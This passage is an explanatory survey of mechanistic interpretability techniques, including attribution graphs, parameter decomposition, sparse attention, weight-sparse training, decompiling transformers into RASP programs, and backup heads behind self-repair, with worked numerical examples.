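The approximation picks a different token from the original model half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a fixed vector called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and LayerNorm denominators at their original values. The result, called the local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on that prompt.

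*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders miss. This makes the match exact, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

With these parts fixed, features affect one another linearly. An attribution graph has nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the output logits. The edge from feature s to feature t is:

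```
edge from s to t  =  a_s · Σ_l  (what s writes at layer l)ᵀ · J_l · (what t reads)
```

Here a_s is the activation of s, and J_l maps a vector from layer l and the position of s to the layer and position of t. J_l sums over all paths that go through residual connections and frozen attention heads but not through another MLP.

Suppose s has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0) at one layer and (0.5, 1) at the next, while t reads the direction (2, 1) at the same position in a later layer. If we leave out attention, the writes add up to (1.5, 1), whose dot product with (2, 1) is 4, so the edge from s to t has weight 2 × 4 = 8. If t also receives −3 from another feature and 1 from an error node, its total input is 6. This is above t's threshold of 2, so its activation is also 6.

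Removing s would leave t with an input of −2 and turn it off. The activation of t would fall by 6, even though the edge from s is 8. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, but because of the threshold, an edge doesn't always equal the effect of removing its source.

One backward pass from a node gives all the edges into it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the same algorithm with existing transcoders. Computing a graph took seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one, with tracing limited to the 7,500 most influential features.

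### Keeping the nodes that influence the logits

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The edges already have sizes, so Ameisen and colleagues can prune without rerunning the model for each one:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1.
2. Multiply the shares along each path from a node to the logits, and add up the results over all such paths. This sum is the node's influence.
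3. Keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

Suppose the logit receives 6 from feature F and −2 from feature G. Their shares, based on absolute values, are 0.75 and 0.25. If F receives 3 from a token and 1 from an error node, the token's influence through F is 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 and the error node's is 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. Using absolute values keeps features like G, which lower the logit, but it can also make two paths look influential when their effects cancel.

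If the matrix A holds the shares, the sum over paths of every length is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Computing this inverse avoids listing the paths.

Pruning typically cuts nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. On one acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from the remaining features and tokens rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87, and keeping 27 lowered it to 0.58.

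This trade-off was worse for earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the circuits Marks and colleagues made small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Cross-layer features also make graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapsed them all into layer-1 features. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of its mechanism.

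### From Dallas to Austin

ACC++ showed a head in Gemma-2 2B fetching "Austin" from the position of "Dallas". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced almost the same prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They grouped features with similar meanings by hand, which gave this simplified graph:

```
"Dallas"   →  "Texas"  ──────────┐
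                                 ├──>  "say Austin"  →  Austin
"capital"  →  "say a capital"  ──┘
```

The graph suggests that the model works out the state first and then its capital, although it also found a shortcut alongside these two steps. To test this in the original model, the researchers pushed each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation:

| Group suppressed | Effect |
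|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, while "Texas" barely changes |
| "say a capital" | The model gives completions that aren't capitals |

They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is stronger evidence than the suppression tests because the graph predicted a specific new answer. Some swaps to places that weren't US states needed larger activations, so those features may fit the same circuit less well.

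Effects on other features are weaker evidence than effects on the output, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the direct effects must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Such predictions can also be slightly wrong. For "36+59", Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

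They also compared graphs with interventions more broadly. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they changed activations in both the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

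Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason the graphs fell short on the rest is that they treat attention as frozen, a limitation that QK attributions partly address. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capitals and letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

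A graph of active features also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and explaining why it answers a question can depend on knowing what turned them off. Other features are too specific. No single feature was active on all twelve prompts that the model completed with "during".

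### Splitting the weights themselves

A transcoder has a different structure from the MLP it imitates, so it could reach the same output in a different way. Bushnaq and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere, avoid this by decomposing the original weights. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as:

```
W  =  Σ_c  u_c v_cᵀ  +  Δ
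```

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a subcomponent, which reads one direction (v_c) and writes one direction (u_c). The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The singular value decomposition in ACC++ has the same form, but VPD can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and it chooses them by their effect on the model's output.

For every token, a second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance, from 0 to 1. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at once. It also requires that the model's output stay nearly the same when the unimportant ones are removed, fully or partly, in any combination. Training tests this with random combinations and with an adversarial search for the most damaging ones.

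The combinations matter because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose two of them contribute 2 and −2 to a logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that always removes them together could discard them. But removing either one alone changes the logit by 2, so VPD has to count both as important.

VPD decomposed the 24 weight matrices in the layers of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, with an average of 205 active per token. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

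An adversary can still do far more damage through the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Complete resistance may be the wrong goal, because an adversary can combine many tiny, otherwise irrelevant effects. The researchers don't yet know how much resistance to require.

VPD had a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its standard training. VPD no longer had a clear advantage when both methods were trained on the same objective, although it performed better than transcoders on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

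### A pronoun in 6 pieces or 150

For "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction by calculating an attribution for each pair of important subcomponents:

```
attribution from s to t  =  (gradient of t's activation with respect to s's, direct routes only)
                            ×  activation of s  ×  importance of s
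```

The strongest attributions formed two paths:

```
"princess"  →  layer-0 MLP  →  layer-3 attention  →  "her"
"lost"      →  layer-0 MLP  →  layer-2 MLP        →  "her"
```

The path from "princess" carries the princess's gender to the next position, through subcomponents that attend to the previous token on almost any text. Removing the last subcomponent on this path changes the model's top prediction to "his". The path from "lost" responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

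The researchers pruned the circuit twice, with and without an adversary, and tested both versions:

| Pruning method | Subcomponents | Probability of "her", ordinary masks | Probability of "her", adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to read and more confident than the full model. It also works when "lady" replaces "princess". But it leaves out the parts the model uses to suppress other answers, so it can produce "her" but doesn't fully explain how the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues think many circuits found with learned masks have the same problem. The larger circuit is more reliable, but they explained only its main paths.

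The adversarially pruned circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents and shared 95 of them with the 150-subcomponent circuit for the princess prompt. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six main subcomponents from the prince circuit, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

Because subcomponents are part of the weights, researchers can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one subcomponent writes at the start of emoticons, so that the model tended to complete them as surprised faces. The edit affected the model's behavior on unrelated text less than fine-tuning on 10 examples did, but more than fine-tuning on 947. They chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to handle them almost exclusively, so other edits may be harder.

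### Closing most of the attention connections

Another option is to make the model itself simpler. In an ordinary head, softmax gives every earlier position some weight, so many tiny connections can carry information. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate that can close a connection completely:

```
gate_ij    =  1 with probability sigmoid(q_i · k_j), otherwise 0
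weight_ij  =  gate_ij × ordinary attention weight
```

Fine-tuning minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near a target. The training objective puts more weight on prediction when the loss is above the target, and more on closing gates when it is below.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 for the original model. This left an average head with far fewer than one open connection per token. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its connections, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25 for the original.

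The researchers then ranked heads and connections by the effect of patching each one, and counted how many were needed to recover 90% of the logit difference. Across IOI, greater-than and other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections. The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads instead of 61 to copy a letter from a repeated sequence.

Sparse attention also simplified attribution graphs. In GPT-2, 90% of the attribution along an edge passed through 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. Finding which heads carried the edges took minutes per graph instead of hours. But these circuits come from the fine-tuned model. The original model may not have used the same connections, even though its loss is similar, so a circuit found this way needs testing in the original.

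### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This sparsity discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons, because each neuron has only a few incoming and outgoing connections.

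They tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they used learned masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything outside it was replaced with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. These sizes aren't comparable with those of head-level circuits, because here a node can be a single neuron and an edge a single weight.

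The complete circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the general quotation-mark signal as its key and the type signal as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

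The main parts of this circuit have 41 edges, 32 of which connect to something outside the task. In another model's circuit for closing lists, the corresponding count was 283, and the researchers doubt they could have traced that circuit without a specific task in mind.

In the list circuit, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same error on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar average.

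A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in a dense comparison model.

The drawback is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

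They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, training the two models' representations to correspond through learned maps called bridges. They then changed the sparse model's signal for quotation-mark type and mapped the change into the dense model, which sharply raised its probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect.

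### What each method costs

| Method | Cost | Error or gap it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoders | An estimated 210 hours on one H100 GPU for a 2-billion-parameter model, or 3,844 hours for 9 billion | Error nodes, and possibly a different mechanism from the MLPs |
| Parameter decomposition | Training pieces for every weight matrix, so far for a 67-million-parameter model | Loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, and supposedly unused pieces can still matter |
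| Sparse attention | Fine-tuning the model | Loss rises by about 0.02 to 0.04, and the circuit belongs to the altered model |
| Weight-sparse training | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of a dense model | The circuit belongs to a new model, with only early evidence of a link to existing ones |

For an existing model with billions of parameters, transcoders are the most practical choice. They leave the model unchanged, and researchers can reuse them on any number of prompts and test the resulting graphs in the original model. Parameter decomposition handles computations spread across several heads better, but it first has to work at a larger scale. Sparse attention is worth trying when too many heads carry the same edge. Weight-sparse models are better suited to studying how a transformer could perform a task. The list circuit shows that findings from these models can sometimes predict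 mistakes in ordinary ones.

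## Turning the surviving paths into a readable program

Gao and colleagues could state a rule for how their weight-sparse model closes lists in text of any length. A pruned graph shows only which components read from which, so a person still has to work out what each one computes before stating such a rule.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* automates much of that work for small models. The method rewrites a trained transformer as a program in which every path is a variable, deletes the lines that don't affect the output, and looks for a simple description of each remaining line.

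### Four operations

RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations imitate the parts of a transformer. The decompiler uses a dialect called D-RASP. Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token and the position number at each place in the input as vectors with a single 1 in them. Four operations build everything else:

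| Operation | What it computes | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | A score q(i)ᵀ A k(j) for each pair of positions, from a query variable q, a key variable k and a matrix A | One term of an attention score |
| aggregate | The sum of one or more selects, then a softmax, then a weighted average of a variable over the positions so far | A head |
| element-wise operation | Any function of the variables at a single position | An MLP |
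| project | A variable times a matrix, giving a score for every vocabulary token | One path's contribution to the logits |

A select can also score the keys without using the query, which suits a head that attends more to certain tokens regardless of the query position.

### Every path becomes a variable

In a model with one layer and one head, the residual stream starts as the token embedding plus the position vector. Multiplying out the attention score gives four terms, one for each pairing of token and position, so the program needs four selects. The head averages both tokens and positions, which takes two aggregates. The full program has 13 lines:

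```
s1, s2, s3, s4  =  select, for each pairing of token and pos as query and key
a1              =  aggregate token, using s1 + s2 + s3 + s4
a2              =  aggregate pos, using the same sum
m               =  element-wise operation on token, pos, a1 and a2
l1 to l5        =  project each of token, pos, a1, a2 and m
prediction      =  softmax of l1 + l2 + l3 + l4 + l5
```

The program's matrices are products of the model's weights. When select pairs tokens with tokens, it uses W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, and the projection of a1 uses W_U W_OV W_E. These are the two token-by-token tables from the one-layer path expansion. In deeper models, a path through several heads multiplies their W_OV matrices together.

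The rows and columns of these matrices represent tokens or positions, not entries in the residual stream, so the program's length doesn't depend on the model's width. The researchers extracted essentially the same program for finding the most common symbol from a model of width 16 and one of width 256.

Unlike a plain sum over paths, the program doesn't need frozen attention patterns, because it adds up the selects before applying the softmax, as the model does. It also applies each element-wise operation to all of an MLP's inputs together. The program gives the same outputs as the model on the one condition that a fixed scaling can replace LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation without changing the model's behaviour. Baroni and colleagues made a similar replacement in their altered GPT-2 models.

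The exact program is usually far too long to read. Suppose a model has four layers of four heads, and each MLP is split by input path. In each layer, a variable can go through one of the four heads or skip them, which multiplies the number of variables by five, and the MLP then doubles it. The two starting variables become 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000. The number of selects grows even faster, because each head needs one for every pair of variables it reads. In the last layer, four heads with 2,000 × 2,000 selects each account for 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines. By the same count, GPT-2 small would need about 6 × 10^32 lines.

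### Deleting lines in groups

Writing out every line before pruning would be impractical for all but the smallest models, so the researchers start with groups of lines. They use trainable gates with a sparsity penalty, and fill the gaps with constants learned by optimal ablation, the method of Li and Janson. Pruning has three stages:

1. Prune the edges between components. Each edge stands for every path that runs through it, so one removal can delete a huge number of lines. The fixed LayerNorm scalings are learned at the same time.
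2. Write out the remaining edges as paths and prune those. If possible, replace each MLP with a sum of smaller functions that each read a single path.
3. Write out the remaining attention scores as pairs of a query path and a key path, and prune the pairs.

Splitting an MLP makes it easier to read, but this only works if its inputs don't interact much, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to their sum. Even so, 88% of the MLP operations in the published programs take input from only one path.

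The researchers judge a program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the original model at every scored position. Even in a long answer, one different token makes the whole input count as a mismatch. They run the pruning with many sparsity settings and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%.

### Naming what remains

The surviving lines still contain learned matrices and functions, which the method tries to replace with named primitives from a small library. The matrix primitives include "same token", "previous position", "every third position" and "the start marker". The method scales their entries by 10,000 so that the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the best match. It keeps a replacement if match accuracy remains above 95% of its value after pruning. If no primitive works, an optimiser pushes the learned matrix's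 entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers, to remove detail that doesn't affect the predictions.

For MLPs, the library includes functions such as leaving the input unchanged, sharpening it or hardening it. Given token frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sharpening by cubes gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, while hardening gives 1, 0 and 0. To test a candidate, the software applies it to 20,000 recorded inputs and fits a matrix that maps the results to the MLP's real outputs. It then reruns the model with the candidate in place. If the candidate works, the software merges the fitted matrix into later lines, and the new variable keeps its readable dimensions.

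When an MLP matches no primitive, the software falls back on comparing the MLP's inputs with their effects further along the path. If the path runs through a head to the logits, the software multiplies the MLP's output by that head's W_OV and then by W_U to show which tokens each input promotes. If the path ends in an attention score, the software shows which pairs of query and key inputs produce high scores. The logit lens would apply W_U directly to the MLP's output, even if the MLP affects the logits only through a later head.

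The fallback can mislead when a path has two MLPs separated by a head that averages over several positions. The second MLP's response to an average generally differs from the average of its responses to the individual inputs, so the effect of any single input is unclear. The software warns the user when this happens.

Across the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of selects, 30% of projections and 19% of MLP operations. A person still has to interpret the remaining operations from heatmaps or lists of inputs and outputs.

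### The most frequent letter in three lines

One task is to name the most frequent letter in a string, such as "o b r o" between a start marker and a separator. The researchers trained a one-layer model and a four-layer model, each with four heads per layer. Their exact programs have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and both shrink to an equivalent of this:

```
1.  freq        =  aggregate token, with no selects
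2.  logits      =  project freq  (10,000 × same token for letters, 0 for markers)
3.  prediction  =  softmax of logits
```

Without any selects, every attention score is zero, so line 1 weights all positions equally and computes how often each token has occurred. Line 2 turns the frequencies into logits. At the separator, the values are:

| | Start marker | o | b | r | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
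| Frequency | 1/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Logit | 0 | 3,333 | 1,667 | 1,667 | 0 |

Setting the markers' logits to zero prevents a tie between the start marker, the letter and the separator in one-letter strings. Only one path remains in the graph, from the token embedding through a head's values to the logits. The two programs matched their models on 99% and 100% of inputs, to the nearest percent.

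### Copying a string, line by line

Another model copies strings in which no token repeats. Given "1 3 4 2" and a separator, it should write "1 3 4 2" and then an end marker. Its program has seven lines, and primitives replaced every matrix except the constant in line 6:

```
1.  s1          =  select: key position is one before the query position
2.  prev        =  aggregate token, using s1
3.  s2          =  select: prev at the key equals token at the query
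                   (if the query is a marker: prev at the key is the start marker)
4.  next        =  aggregate token, using s2
5.  l1          =  project next  (same token, 0 for markers)
6.  l2          =  a constant that slightly favours the end marker
7.  prediction  =  softmax of l1 + l2
```

Lines 1 and 2 do the work of a previous-token head, and lines 3 and 4 that of an induction head. The program shows the key composition between them explicitly, because `prev` appears as the key in line 3. Running the program gives:

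| Current token | Position found by line 3 | Token fetched by line 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | First "1" and the start marker | Half "1", half start marker | 1 |
| 1 | First "3" | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | First "4" | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | First "2" | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Separator | Separator | End marker |

At the separator, line 3 finds two positions because the start marker has nothing before it and can attend only to itself. Line 5 ignores the start marker's half, so "1" gets the highest logit. After the final "2", the fetched token is the separator, which line 5 also ignores. Line 5 then gives every token a logit of zero, and the small constant in line 6 is enough to select the end marker.

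The program also shows why this copying method needs unique tokens. If the string contained "3" twice, line 3 would find two positions and line 4 would mix the tokens that follow them. For strings where only pairs of adjacent tokens are unique, the researchers found programs that match on two tokens instead of one.

### Reading MLPs that match no primitive

In the program for sorting numbers, a select gives more weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and an aggregate combines them, with the most weight on the smallest. An MLP then turns this mixture into a single answer. The MLP matched no primitive, so the program falls back on its recorded inputs and outputs, which show that it promotes the number with the largest weight. When no larger number exists, attention spreads out, and the MLP responds to the diffuse input by promoting the end marker.

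A model that tracks nested brackets is more surprising. At each step, it has to say which symbols can come next when brackets may nest at most four deep. Its program computes the frequencies of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker, and passes them to an MLP. The MLP's inputs and outputs fit three rules:

- Another opening bracket is possible if the frequency of opening brackets minus that of closing ones is less than four times that of the start marker.
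- A closing bracket is possible if opening brackets are more frequent than closing ones.
- The string can end if the two are equally frequent.

The start marker occurs exactly once, so its frequency gives the length of the text. After four opening brackets, the frequencies are 4/5 for opening brackets and 1/5 for the start marker. The difference between the opening and closing bracket frequencies is then 4/5, which equals the limit of 4 × 1/5, so a fifth opening bracket isn't allowed. The weight-sparse model's rule for closing lists doesn't correct for length in this way.

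A decompiled program describes what a particular model learned, which may not be the simplest solution. The program for brackets nested up to four deep has 4 lines, but the one for brackets nested up to two deep has 9. The two-deep model gives opening and closing brackets unequal attention, and more lines contribute to its output.

### Short programs and longer inputs

The choice of tasks comes from a theory about when transformers can handle inputs longer than those they trained on. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) conjectured that transformers tend to do this when a short RASP program solves the task at every length. Later work made the idea more precise with C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that transformers generalise to longer inputs on the tasks C-RASP can express.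 Hahn, a co-author of the decompilation paper, describes a result that identifies exactly which regular languages (those a finite-state machine can recognise) allow this generalisation.

These results concern what transformers can learn. They don't show that a trained model contains a short program, which is what decompilation can test. The researchers trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and counted a model as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They then tried to decompile the best model for each task, and some others, using inputs of up to 150 tokens:

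| Type of task | Tasks where a model generalised | Of these, decompiled | Tasks where none did | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens. The same pattern appears when comparing models on the same task. A two-layer model trained to count from one number to another was 99.3% accurate on the longest inputs and had a readable program. A one-layer model was perfect on training lengths but always wrong on the longest inputs, and the method found no program for it.

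The formal-language successes vary in difficulty. Three of the nine programs use no attention. One of these is a constant, and the other two only look up which symbols can follow the current one. The five generalising models that failed to decompile all depended on the nonlinear part of LayerNorm. One of them had learned a language that C-RASP can't express, so in theory the failure to find a program was expected, but the model's perfect score on longer inputs was not. The researchers suspect that their test for that language was too easy.

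Part of the link between generalisation and readability could come from the test itself. A program has to match the model on long inputs even where the model is wrong, and erratic mistakes are hard to reproduce with a short program. To check this, the researchers took six models that were nearly perfect on training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and required the program to match the model only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three became decompilable, but the other three did not, so some models do reach correct answers in ways the method can't simplify.

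A readable program is strongly associated with generalisation, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Retraining with different random seeds also produced exceptions. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, 2 of 10 models were decompilable although none generalised. On copying with unique pairs, all 10 generalised but only 7 were decompilable.

### What a program adds to a circuit

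The IOI circuit is specific to its sentence templates and token positions, and a position-specific circuit for copying would have the same limitation. The relevant token could be anywhere in the string, so the circuit would need edges from every position. A longer string would need a new circuit. Line 3 of the copying program replaces those edges with one matching rule that works for any string the model can process.

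A program also leaves out where in the model a computation happens. Ten models trained with different random seeds to find the most frequent letter had seven different pruned graphs but the same program. This fits the finding of Bayat Makou and colleagues that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Researchers can check directly whether two circuits do so by comparing their programs.

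### From single tasks to language models

All the decompiled models have at most four layers and four heads per layer, and each was trained on one task. The slides for *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* conclude that a whole language model probably can't become a short program, but that it may contain short subprograms for particular tasks. The induction heads in GPT-2 small are a promising example, since they follow the same steps as lines 1 to 4 of the copying program. Nobody has shown that the full method can extract such a subprogram from a language model. The method would have to separate the relevant paths from everything else the model does, and LayerNorm would have to be replaceable on the inputs for that task.

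Another approach is to train a model that is easy to turn into code. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer whose residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Training gradually forces each head to copy from a single position, and each small MLP typically reads only two numbers. Software can then describe a head as, for example, "copy the previous value", and fit a formula such as 2x + y to an MLP. This avoids most of the difficulty of decompiling, but it doesn't directly explain how standard transformers work.

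So far, programs can imitate only parts of existing language models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python functions that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They scored each function by comparing the predicted and real attention weights on each token, then dividing the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens and the program predicts 1 to 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. On simple children's stories, the best program for each head scored an average of 69% in GPT-2 small and 79% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

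The researchers also replaced some heads' attention patterns with programs, starting with the best matches, and ran the models. In GPT-2 small and Llama, this harmed next-token prediction less than deleting the same heads. But on question-answering tests, GPT-2 small did about equally well whether heads were replaced or deleted, until roughly half of them had been. Many of the early replacements therefore provide little evidence about whether the programs capture anything important. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token, which is easy to imitate. The programs also don't show what a head copies or which earlier components direct its attention, so they can't replace the path-by-path account that D-RASP gives for small models.

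## Finding backup components that act only after an ablation

Although the three name movers in the IOI circuit (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the right name to the output, *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that ablating them reduced the logit difference by only 5%. When the researchers repeated path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads writing the name. They called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers.

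Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, reran the experiment on a single template and added up what each group of heads wrote directly to the logit difference:

| | Normal run | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0.00 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

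The heads' contributions don't add up to the full logit difference because MLPs and other parts also contribute. Deleting heads that supplied 2.52 of the logit difference lowered it by only 0.28. The eight backups contributed 1.11 more after the deletion and the other heads 1.17 more, so about half of the compensation came from outside the backups.

This compensation is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the change in the logit minus the change in the deleted head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the table above, it is 2.24. McGrath and colleagues had found the same effect in 2023 by deleting whole layers on factual prompts, and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda showed that it also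 occurs when single heads are deleted on ordinary text, in several model families.

### Why testing one edge at a time misses backups

Gong and colleagues compared removing heads one at a time with removing them together:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate falls | Fall when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

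Each group hides the other's importance, as heads A and B did in the five-edge graph used to compare pruning methods. ACDC could therefore discard whichever group it tests first and keep the other. The resulting circuit may match the full model well on normal prompts, but it will wrongly predict the effect of deleting its heads.

Ranking heads by the effect of deleting each one from the intact model doesn't reveal the backups either. When Gong and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, none of the eight backups were in the top 20.

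### Negative heads that suppress less

Part of the repair comes from heads that were lowering the correct answer's logit before the ablation. McDougall and colleagues call head 10.7's behavior copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will repeat. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights show both halves of this behaviour. For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues computed a table of how attending to any token changes every logit:

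```
W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)
```

MLP0, the first MLP, is treated as part of the token embedding. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token put it among the ten whose logits fell most.

For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a residual stream that predicts the token. The keys were tokens as they appear after the first MLP. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the highest score went to the key for the predicted token. The match was much weaker when the query was also a token as it appears after the first MLP, so the head responds more to the token the model is predicting than to the current token. This comparison was needed because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, and a head that simply matched identical tokens might have produced the first result.

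To test how much of the head's behavior this explains, the researchers removed all of its output except the part that lowered the logits of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted, keeping only what came from those tokens. On web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. The account isn't detailed enough to predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly.

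Self-repair follows from this mechanism. The name movers write "John", which makes head 10.7 attend to "John" and push its logit down. Without the name movers, head 10.7 has less of a prediction to suppress. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, account for 39% of the repair by later heads on IOI. Head 11.10 also compensates when 10.7 is deleted, because it then has a stronger prediction to suppress.

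### Backup heads that copy more

The backup name movers react in the opposite way. By multiplying the name movers' OV matrices with later heads' QK matrices, McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, while negative heads attend more:

| Type of head | While the name movers write "John" | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to "John" and lowers its logit | Attends less, so lowers the logit less |
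| Backup | Attends less to "John" | Attends more and copies it |

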